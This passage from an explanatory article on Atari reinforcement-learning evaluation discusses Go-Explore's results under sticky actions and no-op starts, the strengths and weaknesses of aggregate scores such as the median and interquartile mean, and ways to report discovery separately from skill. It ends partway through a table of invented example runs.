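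Loading a saved state prevents derailment, where an agent is thrown off its route on the way back. Derailment makes long routes very hard for epsilon-greedy agents. The program could also return by replaying the recorded actions, but Lehman and colleagues found that it completed the first level 45 times faster by loading states.

A lot depends on what counts as the same cell. The simplest version shrinks the screen to 11 by 8 grey squares with eight possible shades, and treats two screens as the same cell if they then look identical. Another version uses game-specific knowledge. In Montezuma's Revenge, it defines a cell by the explorer's position, the room, the level and the number of keys held, which a simple hand-written program extracts from the screen. This knowledge only helps to organise the archive, and the neural network that finally plays the game receives only the screen as input.

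In Montezuma's Revenge, the exploration phase without game-specific knowledge reached an average of 37 rooms and completed the first level in 65% of runs, compared with 57 of 100 runs in the 2019 paper by Ecoffet and colleagues. With game-specific knowledge, it averaged 238 rooms and more than nine levels. In Pitfall, the version with this knowledge visited all 255 rooms and collected over 60,000 points, while the version without it found 22 rooms and no treasure. Lehman and colleagues suspect that the latter did poorly because many of Pitfall's rooms look the same.

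All of these are discoveries. The exploration phase produces recordings that, like the Brute's, have r = 1 and r′ near 0 in the earlier model.

A recording's score can also be a poor guide to how far the explorer got. Each level ends in a treasure room, where the player normally has a short time to collect gems. The bug mentioned earlier removes this limit, and Ecoffet and colleagues found that it occurred in 51 of 57 best trajectories. Two recordings that complete the same level can therefore have very different scores, depending on how long the player stays in the treasure room.

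### Training on the recordings

The second phase, called robustification, is meant to turn the recordings into a skill. It uses the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen developed to learn from a human player's recording. The agent starts near the end of the recording and practises until it scores at least as well from there as the recording does. The algorithm then moves the starting point a little earlier and repeats the process until the agent can play from the beginning of the game.

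This avoids most of the exploration problem. In the cliff walk described earlier, a random walker needs about a million steps to reach a reward 20 positions away. An agent that starts one position from the reward has a 50% chance of reaching it with its next action. Once it has learned that action, it can start one position further back, where again only one choice is unknown. If a single success were enough to learn each action, the agent would need only about 40 attempts.

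The agent learns from the game's points with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and can depart from the recorded actions if something else works better. Researchers add random disturbances during this phase, so the agent has to cope with them from each starting point before it moves to the next.

Ecoffet and colleagues' success rate on the first level rose from 40% with one recording to five out of five with ten recordings from different exploration runs. Five attempts is a small sample, but if the true success rate were 40%, all five would succeed only about 1% of the time.

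On Montezuma's Revenge, the trained networks got further than the recordings they had learned from. The game has three distinct levels, and later ones are almost identical to the third except for the timing of events and the score on the screen. Networks trained on three levels completed an average of 29 in the 2018 tests and 49.7 in the 2019 paper. A memorised series of actions would soon have failed in the later levels, where the hazards move at different times, so this is good evidence of closed-loop play. But the rooms were familiar, so we can't infer how the networks would do in new ones.

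In Pitfall, the exploration phase found over 60,000 points, but the first networks trained on its recordings could reliably earn only a little over 21,000. Longer recordings were hard to learn from, possibly because rooms that look the same can require different actions. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues still could not train networks on full-length Pitfall recordings.

### The same networks with sticky actions

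Lehman and colleagues' original post of 26 November 2018 gave only no-op results. They wrote that they had not known about the shift towards sticky actions, and on 3 December they added results for the same networks with sticky actions. On 12 December they added results for networks that had also trained with sticky actions. The 2019 and 2021 papers trained with sticky actions in the second phase and tested with both sticky actions and no-ops. These are the mean scores:

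| Results | Test conditions | Montezuma's Revenge, without knowledge | Montezuma's Revenge, with knowledge | Pitfall, with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2018 | No-op starts | 35,410 | 469,209 | Over 21,000 |
| 3 December 2018, same networks | Sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| 12 December 2018, retrained | Sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |
| 2019 paper | Both | 43,763 | 666,474 | Almost 60,000 |
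| 2021 paper | Both | 43,791 | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

The test of 3 December is unusually informative because it evaluated the same networks under different rules, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues changed several rules and also retrained Rainbow. On Montezuma's Revenge, the networks without game-specific knowledge scored 55% of their earlier mean, while those with it scored only 15%. On Pitfall, the networks scored about 22% of their earlier mean.

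The networks with knowledge probably lost more because their scores came from many more levels in a row. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of completing each level before the game ends. It then completes p/(1 − p) levels on average, so an average of 29 levels implies that p is about 97%. At roughly 16,200 points per level, a score of 72,543 corresponds to 4.5 levels, or a p of about 82%. A drop in p from 97% to 82% would therefore be enough to remove 85% of the score. This estimate is rough because the levels aren't equally hard and some of the original episodes ran into a time limit.

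Some networks reached level 159 and scored over 2 million. With the same estimated 97% chance of completing each level, an agent would get that far about once in 200 episodes. The maximum score and the mean of 469,209 could thus come from agents of the same ability.

Late button presses can cost any player points, so the drop of 3 December does not by itself prove that the networks had memorised anything. After retraining with sticky actions, the networks without domain knowledge recovered to 96% of their no-op score, so nearly all of their loss had come from a lack of practice with late presses and very little from the game becoming harder. The networks with domain knowledge recovered to 60%, which corresponds to about a 95% chance of completing each level by the estimate above. Lehman and colleagues thought that more training would raise these scores, and the 2019 means exceeded even the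 original no-op results.

One of the retrained Pitfall networks scored 64,616 in its best episode after learning from a recording with a score of only 22,505. It must have applied what it had learned to parts of the game that the recording did not cover. But the mean across the networks was 20,527, so such episodes were clearly not typical.

### Human scores and time limits

Go-Explore has been compared with three human scores on Montezuma's Revenge: the usual reference player's average of 4,753 points, expert players' average of 34,900, and the human record of 1,219,200 cited by Lehman and colleagues. Their first network without game-specific knowledge beat the expert average by 510 points with no-op starts. With sticky actions, it scored well below that average, and still slightly below it after retraining. The 2019 result of 43,763 was above the expert average again. If the experts played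 with normal controls, the sticky-action comparison was somewhat unfair to Go-Explore.

The human record is the best of an unknown number of games by many players. Lehman and colleagues compared it with Go-Explore's best score, which is reasonable as a test of what is possible. Go-Explore's mean score of 469,209 was 38% of the record. In the 2019 paper, the mean was 55% of the record, while the best run reached 18,003,200 points after the researchers removed the time limit. That run scored 27 times the mean, so it is a poor guide to how a typical network would score.

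By 2021, Go-Explore's mean score of 1,731,645 was higher than the human record, a much stronger result than if only its maximum had been. The mean might have been higher still without the default limit of 400,000 frames, just under two hours of play. *First return, then explore* reports that one agent, playing without this limit, frequently scored over 40 million points in about 58 hours of game time.

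The 2021 work also applied stricter rules when it listed earlier records. It left out results tested only with no-ops and maximum scores reported without an average. Under these rules, the original results of 26 November 2018 would not have counted as a record.

### Discovery and skill in eleven games

*First return, then explore* gives scores for both phases in eleven games, without game-specific knowledge. They allow a more general comparison between what Go-Explore found and what its networks learned to do with sticky actions. These are seven of the games:

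| Game | Exploration phase | After training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 13,385 | 7,588 | 57% |
| Venture | 3,074 | 2,281 | 74% |
| Solaris | 20,306 | 19,671 | 97% |
| Pitfall | 6,945 | 6,954 | 100% |
| Private Eye | 60,529 | 95,756 | 158% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 43,791 | 177% |
| Centipede | 613,815 | 1,422,628 | 232% |

An exploration score is the highest score at the end of any episode in a run, averaged over 50 runs. The score after training is the chosen checkpoint's mean score over 1,000 new test episodes, averaged over five runs. A share below 100% thus means the networks did not reliably match the best score of a typical exploration run.

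Some shares exceed 100% because each network learned from ten exploration runs and could follow the best of them, and because training is better than random search at collecting small extra rewards along a route. In Gravitar and Venture, the networks may have needed more training, or some recorded routes may have relied on timing that no player can reproduce with sticky actions.

The paper also reports that the exploration phase found better-than-human scores in all 55 games tested and beat the best earlier algorithms in 85.5% of them. Because of the cost, the researchers did not train networks for 44 of these games. The 55-game result is therefore based on recordings in a deterministic emulator, while the earlier algorithms' scores are averages from tests with sticky actions. We know that an agent can repeat such a score when its button presses come late only for the eleven games with trained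 networks.

### Should training be random as well?

Retraining with sticky actions answered one objection to the original announcement. Irpan had objected to comparing Go-Explore's no-op scores with RND's sticky-action scores, but he expected that repeating the second phase with sticky actions would easily fix this. His main objection was to how Go-Explore trained. The exploration phase needs a game that is deterministic or lets the program load saved states, and the backward algorithm also needs saved states, whereas RND used neither determinism nor saved states.

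Irpan argued that a solution found without randomness may be impossible to make reliable. He gave the example of an archery game with a tiny target worth 100 points and a wider one worth 50. It is best to aim at the tiny target when there is no wind, but at the wide one when the wind is strong and unpredictable. If the search takes place without wind, it will record a perfect shot at the tiny target, and the second phase will try to teach the agent a shot that nobody can make reliably in the wind.

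Suppose an archer in the wind hits the tiny bullseye, worth 100 points, 10% of the time and the wide one, worth 50, 90% of the time. Aiming at the tiny one earns 10 points on average, and aiming at the wide one earns 45. The backward algorithm would start the agent with its bow already pointing at the tiny bullseye and keep it there until it matched the recorded 100 points, which it can't do on average. The 2021 version partly guards against this by starting some training episodes at the normal start of the game, where the agent is free to find a different solution.

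Lehman and colleagues replied that whether an algorithm must handle randomness during training depends on what the game stands for. If engineers have a simulator, as they often do in robotics, they can switch off its randomness while searching for a solution and switch it back on to make the solution reliable. Only the final agent has to cope with randomness, and Lehman and colleagues saw no reason to give up a method that solves otherwise unsolvable problems. Without a simulator, the agent has to learn in the real world, so the algorithm must handle randomness throughout. They proposed a separate benchmark for each case and acknowledged that they had not tested Go-Explore on the second, where RND still held the record.

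Toromanoff and colleagues took the opposite view in their proposed evaluation standard, SABER. They discussed Go-Explore and required the same conditions in training and testing, arguing that this is closer to realistic tasks. Irpan's view was similar, but he based it on the purpose of the benchmark. He argued that people accept any method that wins at problems like chess, but that in most reinforcement-learning benchmarks, researchers deliberately ignore some of what they know about the task to develop methods that will work elsewhere. An algorithm that relies on saved states can't be used in many of those other settings.

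Both sides have a point, partly because they are asking different questions. Adding randomness during testing is enough to show whether a trained agent can earn its score again. The network that averaged 33,836 points with sticky actions could do so, regardless of how its recordings were made. But the comparison with RND was also supposed to show which algorithm explores better, and for that it matters a great deal that only Go-Explore could save its progress.

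The results suggest that the archery problem was not serious in Montezuma's Revenge. The networks without game-specific knowledge recovered nearly all of their score after retraining. Those with such knowledge recovered only 60% at first, but the networks in the 2019 paper, which had also trained with sticky actions, beat the original score. The problem could still be serious in other tasks. The Go-Explore group described one in *First return, then explore*, where a robot has to cross a busy highway with different traffic every time. The robot can't reliably cross on foot, but there is a safe overpass some distance away.

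Suppose the highway has eight lanes and the robot has an even chance of getting across each one. It would cross all eight in only one attempt out of 256. If it can save its state after each lane and try again from there, it needs about 16 single-lane attempts. Go-Explore also prefers shorter routes when the score is the same, so the lucky dash would replace the bridge route in the archive, and the second phase would have only the dash to learn from.

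One remedy the paper suggests is to run the exploration phase many times with different random events and keep only the routes that work repeatedly. Another is to make the program return to each cell by playing, under random conditions, and to record how often it succeeds. The program could then keep the longer route until it had learned to follow the shorter one reliably. The researchers did not build this safeguard, because Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall didn't need it, but they did build a version of Go-Explore that returns to cells by playing.

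### Returning without saved states

Policy-based Go-Explore uses a neural network instead of saved states to reach the end of the best known route. The network receives the screen and a goal, which is a cell further along that route. When it reaches that cell, or a slightly later one, it gets a reward and a new goal. At the end of the route, it starts exploring. Sticky actions apply throughout training, so a route is useful only if the network can follow it when some of its button presses come late.

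The program still takes random actions in half of its exploration attempts. In the other half, the network plays towards nearby cells or others in the archive. The two methods did about equally well at first, but by the end the network had discovered over four times as many cells as random actions had, because it only had to learn once how to get past a given type of obstacle.

Policy-based Go-Explore averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall over ten runs with game-specific knowledge. For these scores, the researchers had the trained network try to return to the highest-scoring cell in its archive, 100 times for each checkpoint. The test therefore measured how well the network could repeat the best result it had already found.

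These scores are 6% and 20% of what the 2021 version with saved states achieved, but giving up saved states may account for only part of the gap. The policy-based score counts only the points earned on the way to one known cell, while the saved-state version's networks could keep playing through level after level. The policy-based scores were also still rising when training stopped, after 12 billion frames on Montezuma's Revenge and 10 billion on Pitfall.

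Game-specific knowledge alone doesn't explain the result. *First return, then explore* cites an agent that used the same knowledge with a conventional exploration bonus and scored 12,240 on Montezuma's Revenge, about an eighth as much. But the policy-based version was tested only with this knowledge, so we can't infer from its scores how well it would explore using only the screen.

DTSIL, a similar algorithm that another group developed independently, also returns to earlier cells by playing, but it was tested without sticky actions. After both had trained for 3.2 billion frames, policy-based Go-Explore was ahead by roughly 18,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,000 on Pitfall, even though it was tested with sticky actions. In the Go-Explore group's preliminary experiments, removing sticky actions had made the problem much easier. Agent57, a 2020 DeepMind algorithm that also learns without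 saved states, beat the human reference score in every game of the benchmark, but again without sticky actions.

More recent agents that learn without saved states and from a single stream of play score far lower. Wayfarer, for example, averaged 4,187 points on Montezuma's Revenge. Policy-based Go-Explore trained on 240 copies of the game at once and for many times more frames than Wayfarer, and it had access from the start to its current room and its character's position.

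## Averages and medians over many games

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall are only two of the 57 games on which researchers usually test Atari agents. Most papers summarise results across the suite in one number, and an agent can score very well on it without ever reaching the first key in Montezuma's Revenge.

### The human-normalized score

Games count points on very different scales. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, while those in Chopper Command can reach 999,900, as Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, points out. A plain average would depend almost entirely on games like Chopper Command. Researchers therefore rescale each score first:

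human-normalized score = 100% × (agent − random play) / (human reference − random play)

Normalized scores set random play at 0% and a reference score at 100%. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play scores 0 points and the usual reference is 4,753. Go-Explore's 2019 mean scores in that game were 43,763 points without game-specific knowledge and 666,474 with it, which normalize to 921% and 14,022%. In Pitfall, random play loses 229 points, so an agent that never moves gets 3.4% for scoring 0.

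The percentages depend heavily on the reference player. Some papers use a human score of 4,367 for Montezuma's Revenge, which raises a result from 921% to 1,002%. Measured against the human record, as Toromanoff and colleagues proposed, the same score is 3.6%.

### Five ways to combine the scores

These are the most common summaries of a 57-game suite:

- The mean is the sum of the 57 game scores divided by 57.
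- The median is the 29th score when the 57 are in order.
- The interquartile mean (IQM) is the mean of the middle half of all scores, pooled over games and runs. With five runs per game there are 285 scores. The IQM leaves out the lowest 71 and the highest 71, and averages the other 143.
- The capped mean counts every game score above 100% as 100%, and every score below 0% as 0%, before averaging.
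- The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of 100%. A run at 30% has a shortfall of 70 points and a run at 400% has none, so a lower gap is better.

Researchers usually average the runs of each game before computing the mean, median or capped mean across games. The IQM and the optimality gap use each run's score separately, which matters a lot when only one run scores high by luck.

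### One game goes from failure to success

Suppose an agent scores 0% in seven sparse-reward games, including Montezuma's Revenge. In the other 50 games it scores 10%, 20%, 30% and so on up to 500%, with the same result in all five runs. Now suppose that only its Montezuma's Revenge score changes:

| Montezuma's Revenge | Mean | Median | IQM | Capped mean | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
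| All five runs score 0 | 223.7% | 220% | 220% | 79.8% | 20.2% |
| One run scores 43,763, four score 0 | 226.9% | 220% | 222% | 81.6% | 19.8% |
| All five runs score 43,763 | 239.8% | 230% | 230% | 81.6% | 18.4% |
| One run scores 666,474, four score 0 | 272.9% | 230% | 222% | 81.6% | 19.8% |
| All five runs score 666,474 | 469.7% | 230% | 230% | 81.6% | 18.4% |

A score of 43,763 in every run adds 16 percentage points to the mean. A score of 666,474 in every run adds 246 points, which more than doubles the mean even though the agent plays the other 56 games exactly as before. A single lucky run of 666,474 out of five adds 49 points, three times as much as five successful runs of 43,763.

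The median changes only if a game moves from one side of the middle rank to the other. If one of the five runs scores 43,763, the game's average is 184%, still below the median, which stays at 220%. If that run scores 666,474 instead, the average is 2,804% and the median moves up one rank to 230%. The median would also be 230% if all five runs had succeeded.

The interquartile mean (IQM) better separates one lucky run from success in all five. One lucky run changes one of the 285 scores and raises the IQM by 2 points, however high its score, while success in all five runs raises it by 10.

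In the capped mean, the game counts as 100% in all four rows with a success, because even one run of 43,763 lifts the game's average above that limit. The optimality gap applies the limit to each run, so it falls by 0.35 percentage points for one successful run and by 1.75 for five. Luck within a run can still go undetected. An agent that earns 43,763 points in one test episode out of ten and 0 in the others averages 92% of the human reference, a shortfall of only 8 percentage points.

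Smaller improvements in sparse-reward games may not affect the median or the IQM. If the agent went from 0% to 70% in every run of all seven games, both would stay at 220%, because those games would remain in the bottom quarter. The mean and the capped mean would rise by 8.6 points, and the optimality gap would fall by the same amount.

The median can also stay high despite widespread failure. If the agent's scores on its 28 lowest-scoring games all fell to 0%, the median would still be 220%, while the IQM would drop to about 150% and the capped mean to 51%. Agarwal and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer the IQM, since the median can stay the same even when nearly half the scores are zero.

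### Where the sparse-reward games fall

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* lists seven games as having hard exploration and sparse rewards: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. The paper puts Skiing in its easy group, although the game gives its whole score at the end of the episode.

These seven sparse-reward games usually end up near the bottom of an agent's results. For example, in *Hadamax Encoding*, Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet (2025) changed the part of the neural network that processes the screen in PQN, a simplified relative of DQN, and trained the new agent, Hadamax-PQN, five times on each of 57 games. Measured against the usual reference scores, all seven games are among its 14 lowest, just under a quarter of the suite.

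However, the agent did not fail in all seven games. It averaged 33.7 points in Freeway, about 14% above the human reference, and 940.7 in Venture, 79% of the reference. Freeway is near the bottom only because the agent beat the human by much more in most other games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 0, as did the two versions of PQN that Kooi and colleagues compared it with.

The headline result is an 80% improvement over ordinary PQN in the 57-game median. Venture contributed nothing to this, although PQN scored only 18.1 points there. Both agents' Venture scores rank below the median, so the new agent's median would have been the same if it had also scored 18.1 on that game.

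Easy games can dominate aggregate scores in different ways, depending on the aggregate. The median depends on the games ranked near the middle of an agent's scores. For most agents these games have frequent rewards, so the median doesn't show whether the agent failed to find rewards in games where they are sparse. The IQM depends on more games but usually has the same limitation. The mean depends most on the games where the agent beats the human reference by the largest factor, and these can also be easy. In the comparison of 55 games by Agarwal and colleagues, two agents scored above 5,000% in James Bond, which alone adds at least 91 percentage points to each agent's mean. If the game with the huge score is Montezuma's Revenge instead, a single discovery can raise the mean enough to be mistaken for general ability.

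Fan gives the example of Go-Explore, which ranks above Agent57 on mean score alone, even though Fan finds its results poor in games such as Breakout and Boxing. "Poor" presumably means relative to other leading agents, since Go-Explore's exploration phase reached better-than-human scores in all 55 games tested in the later paper.

### Small sets of games

Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, estimated that a single run of Rainbow on all 57 games would cost between $10,670 and $35,759 in rented computing. To reduce the cost, they looked for a few games whose scores could predict an agent's median over all 57.

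"Atari-5: Distilling the Arcade Learning Environment down to Five Games" collected published scores for 62 algorithms and took logarithms so that very high scores would not dominate. It then tried every set of five eligible games, fitting a weighted sum of their scores to the known medians. The best set, Atari-5, is Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert, and its predictions are typically within about 10% of the true median. Atari-3 keeps only Battle Zone, Name This Game and Phoenix. Atari-10 adds Amidar, Bowling, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master and River Raid to Atari-5.

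None of the three sets contains any of the seven sparse-reward games, because the sets were chosen to predict an algorithm's median score. Many algorithms do no better than random play in the hard-exploration games, so scores on those games do little to predict the median. The seven games used in the first DQN paper also included no sparse-reward game.

Aitchison and colleagues also prove that a score based on only some of the games cannot reflect every improvement, because two agents that differ only in a game outside the set get the same score. Atari-10 leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, so two agents could have identical Atari-10 scores even if one completes the game's first level every time and the other never leaves the first room.

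Atari-10 explains 80% of the variation in log scores across the whole suite. The Atari-5 paper acknowledges that Atari-5 predicts the hard-exploration games poorly, and recommends testing those games individually if they matter for an algorithm. Kooi and colleagues applied their change to another algorithm, C51, and found a gain of about 70% on Atari-10, but that figure doesn't show whether the change helps on sparse-reward games.

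A method that predicts the median can also carry over problems from the original protocol. When Aitchison and colleagues tested their method on Go-Explore, it predicted a median of 1,620%, and the true median was 1,446%. Since Go-Explore has trained networks for only eleven games, both numbers must come mostly from its recordings, which may not work with sticky actions.

Choosing games by how well an earlier agent played them can exclude failures from the average. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network to play 41 games, taken from a list of 46 in which DQN had done significantly better than random play. Montezuma's Revenge can't meet that condition because DQN and random play both score 0.

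Lee and colleagues describe their agent as reaching 126% of human-level performance simultaneously across all the games. That figure is an interquartile mean (IQM) from a single training run, so it is in effect the mean of the middle 21 games. The agent could have reached it while scoring far below the human reference in its ten lowest games.

### Agent57 and the worst games

Agent57's developers wanted an agent that would beat the human reference in every game, so they needed a measure in which success in one game could not make up for failure in another. They used the capped mean, which reaches 100% only if the agent at least matches the reference in every game. An agent that scores 0% in one game and at least 100% in the other 56 has a capped mean of 98.2%.

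Agent57 reached 100%. Aitchison and colleagues list its ordinary median as 1,975%, slightly below the 2,041% for MuZero, an algorithm that learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. Fan notes that MuZero also had the higher mean. Which agent is better therefore depends on whether we care more about very high scores in some games or about having no failures.

Agent57's developers also reported low percentiles of its scores. In a suite of 57 games, the 5th percentile lies between the third-lowest and fourth-lowest scores. An agent that gets 0% in four games therefore has a 5th percentile of 0%, however well it does in the other 53. Low percentiles are useful for detecting that an agent fails in some games, but they may not reflect partial progress. If an agent scored 0% in seven games and then solved one of them, Montezuma's Revenge, its 5th percentile would still be 0%.

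Fan objects that a capped mean gives no credit for play beyond the human reference, which is often far below what skilled players can do. It also leaves out the amount of training, which for Agent57 was about 100 billion frames per game, or nearly 53 years of continuous play. Agent57 played without sticky actions, so even its perfect capped mean doesn't show that it could earn its rewards again if button presses took effect late.

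### Does progress on Montezuma's Revenge carry over?

A large gain in one sparse-reward game is better evidence of general ability if the method behind it also helps in other games. In 2019, Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues found that exploration bonuses tuned on Montezuma's Revenge brought little improvement elsewhere.

*Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mahankali, Hong and colleagues, 2024) cites this work and a later study for a similar conclusion. Exploration bonuses beat simpler methods that add random noise to an agent's behaviour in a few hard-exploration games, but the two approaches do about equally well on average when easy games are included.

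The results in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* already pointed this way. The paper compares a standard algorithm, A3C, with a version that receives an exploration bonus. Both trained for 200 million frames on 60 games with sticky actions. These are some of the average scores:

| Game | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 27.3 |
| Gravitar | 205 | 246 |
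| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.06 | 142.5 |
| Pitfall | −9 | −156 |
| Private Eye | 95 | 100 |
| Solaris | 2,157 | 2,176 |
| Venture | 0 | 0 |
| Kangaroo | 47 | 5,476 |
| H.E.R.O. | 32,613 | 15,077 |
| Up and Down | 34,363 | 8,706 |

Of the seven sparse-reward games, only Freeway had a large improvement in score. The score in Kangaroo, which the paper classifies as easy to explore, rose much more than the score in Montezuma's Revenge, while the scores in H.E.R.O. and Up and Down fell by more than half. In a three-way comparison that also included DQN, the version without a bonus scored best in 26 games and the version with one scored best in 24.

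The bonus made complete failure less common. A3C failed to beat random play by at least 50% in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it. A mean or median over the suite might not show this, because gains in some games and losses in others partly cancel out.

In the same paper's best-known result, a version of DQN with the bonus averaged 3,439 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 100 million frames. That was a record at the time and 72% of the human reference score, but it would raise a 57-game mean, capped or uncapped, by only 1.3 percentage points. The median would not change for any agent whose median was already above 72%. Researchers who used only aggregates could easily have overlooked a real advance in exploration, though it was limited to very few games.

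### In defence of the IQM

Researchers use medians and interquartile means (IQMs) to decide which of two algorithms is generally better when they can do only a few runs, not to test whether an agent has a skill in each game. Agarwal and colleagues note that five runs on each of more than 50 games take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, so asking for 50 or 100 runs per game is unrealistic.

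With so few runs, a summary that one lucky discovery can change greatly is a poor predictor of new runs. In the 57-game example, the mean changed by 49 points depending on whether one of the five runs found 666,474 points. An algorithm with a small but real improvement in 40 games could have a lower mean than a rival that happened to have such a run.

The median avoids this problem but is statistically inefficient, because its value depends directly on only one or two games. Agarwal and colleagues showed this on the Atari 100k benchmark by comparing the algorithm SPR with an imaginary version whose scores were higher by a fixed percentage. With the median, they needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. They needed far fewer with the IQM, because it averages the middle half of all the scores.

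The median from a few runs can also be consistently too high or too low. For SPR, the typical median from five runs differed from the median from 100 runs by 3 percentage points, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a rival algorithm.

This is a good argument for using the IQM to rank algorithms, but it gives no reason to think that an agent with a high IQM can play Montezuma's Revenge. Agarwal and colleagues don't suggest otherwise. They recommend reporting the IQM with a confidence interval, alongside the optimality gap and a graph of the whole distribution of scores.

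Their reanalysis of well-known algorithms on 55 games shows why the IQM should be reported alongside other aggregates, because the ranking changed with the aggregate used. The newer algorithms tended to have higher IQMs, but their optimality gaps suggested that they did worse in the games where agents were still below the human reference. Much of the apparent progress had therefore come from games that agents already played well.

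### What recent papers report

Practice still varied in 2025 and 2026. Kooi and colleagues followed the older convention of using the median over 57 games as their main result. They also included a graph of the share of games above each score and a table of the final score in every game. Only the table shows the three zeros for Montezuma's Revenge.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ANO*, reported the IQM, median and mean together, using software that Agarwal and colleagues had released. ANO is a variant of the PPO algorithm with a different limit on how far each update can change the policy. They compared it with four other algorithms, with five runs on each of 40 games, and chose the best settings for each method:

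| Algorithm | IQM | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANO | 93.5% | 80.8% | 386% |
| PAPO | 92.9% | 72.4% | 400% |
| SPO | 90.1% | 75.5% | 391% |
| PPO | 88.7% | 72.0% | 389% |
| TRPO | 34.6% | 24.1% | 255% |

ANO came first on the IQM and the median but fourth on the mean. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a few games with extreme scores, and the results support this explanation, since every algorithm's mean is more than four times its IQM. Their 95% confidence interval for ANO's lead over PAPO on the IQM ran from −10 to +11 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't establish which is better.

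When Zhang and colleagues changed one setting to let ANO make larger changes to its policy, its mean rose to 553%, the highest of any version they tested, but its IQM fell to 82.5% and its median to 61.3%. Reporting only the mean would have made this version look best, although it did worse on the middle half of the scores.

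## Reporting discovery and skill separately

An aggregate score over many games can't show whether an agent did badly in one of them because it rarely found the reward or because it found the reward and couldn't earn it again. Researchers can measure discovery and skill separately if they record when each run first reaches a reward and then test the trained agents on it. In the earlier model, they would report d (the share of runs that discover the reward) and r (the success rate afterwards) as well as the mean score, which depends on both.

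### Measuring discovery

To calculate the discovery share, d, researchers need to choose the reward beforehand and log every time an agent earns it in training. One success in a whole run is enough to count as discovery, so even random play can have a high share. At the rate Salimans and Chen estimated, a random player would reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge about 100 times in a standard run, which would put its discovery share near 100%. *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) reports a case of discovery without skill, in which the comparison agent, A2C, found the key in a handful of episodes, too few to show in the combined results of 25 runs. The discovery share is more informative for rewards that random play would almost never reach, such as completing the first level.

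The number of frames until the first reward can distinguish algorithms that all eventually find it, but it depends heavily on chance. If a random player has the same small chance of finding the reward at every step and takes 500,000 steps on average, one run in 20 will find it within about 26,000 steps and one in 20 will need more than 1.5 million. An average over five such runs would have a standard error of about 45% of the true mean.

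Runs that never find the reward have no discovery time, and leaving them out of the average favours unreliable algorithms. If two of an algorithm's ten runs find the reward after 10 million frames and the other eight fail, its average over successful runs is 10 million. An algorithm that finds the reward after 50 million frames in all ten runs would look five times slower. Plotting the share of runs that have found the reward by each point in training avoids this problem, because failed runs keep the curve below 100%.

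In Montezuma's Revenge, researchers also count rooms, which lets them see progress between rewards. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* read the explorer's location from the console's memory at every step. After 50 million frames, DQN with an exploration bonus had visited 15 rooms and averaged 2,461 points, while DQN without the bonus had visited only two rooms. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) separately graphs the number of rooms, the episode score and the highest episode score. Its agent, OPIQ, reliably explored 12 rooms, also in 50 million frames. Each graph shows the median of four runs, so a median score stays at 0 until at least two runs have found a reward.

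A count of rooms visited over all of training includes rooms the agent entered only once. The average number of rooms visited per episode is closer to a measure of skill, because a room raises the average much only if the agent reaches it regularly. *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (2020) used this average for agents that explored without receiving the game's points. Its agent, MaxRenyi, visited only slightly more rooms than RND, but its play would have earned more points.

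The researchers then trained the agents for specific goals, such as crossing a certain room. Some agents made a detour to fetch an extra key, which the researchers counted as a failure. MaxRenyi failed in two of five runs and RND in all five. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large in MaxRenyi's favour about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that MaxRenyi is better. Still, similar room counts don't guarantee that agents will use those rooms equally well later.

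At each checkpoint of one Wayfarer run, Lintunen and Machado sorted the agent's stored experience by room. The store holds only the last million decisions, or 2% of a full run, so a room disappears from the record if the agent stops going there. They also checked how often the network ranked one of its reusable behaviours above a single joystick action. It did so often soon after the agent reached a new room, and less often as the room became familiar. They suggest that the agent was refining a rough route into precise play, which would be the step from discovery to skill, but one run is weak evidence for this.

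### Measuring skill

The success rate after discovery, r, is an average over the runs that found the reward in training. To calculate it, researchers need saved checkpoints and a record of whether each test episode succeeded. A test of 100 five-minute episodes takes 1.8 million frames, less than 1% of a standard run.

A low success rate may only mean that the agent found the reward late. In a run of 200 million frames, an agent that first earns the reward after 190 million has 10 million left to practise, while one that finds it after 20 million has 180 million. Testing each agent a fixed number of frames after it first finds the reward would make the comparison fairer, though it requires frequent checkpoints. The success rate also needs to appear beside the discovery share, because an algorithm that finds the reward in one run out of 50, and then earns it every time, has a success rate of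 100%.

Researchers can distinguish skill from memorised play by retesting the same networks with different starts or disturbed actions, changing nothing else, and reporting how far the success rate falls. Sticky actions are not a new disturbance for networks that trained with them, so human starts would be a more informative test in that case.

A large fall in success rate does not prove memorisation, but retraining the agent with the disturbance can help find the cause, as it did for Go-Explore. A small fall is good evidence of skill only if the original success rate was high, because a rate near zero cannot fall much.

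### Ten invented runs

The runs in this example are invented. The game has a single reward of 5,000 points, which an agent can earn once per episode. In each run, an agent trains for 200 million frames without sticky actions, then plays 100 test episodes without them and 100 with them.

| Run | First reward, in millions of frames | Successes in 100 episodes | Successes with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
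| 1 | 12 | 96 | 90 |
| 2 | 35 | 100 | 4 |
| 3 | 60 | 88 | 81 |
| 4 | 140 | 40 | 35 |
| 5 | 185 | 2 | 1 |
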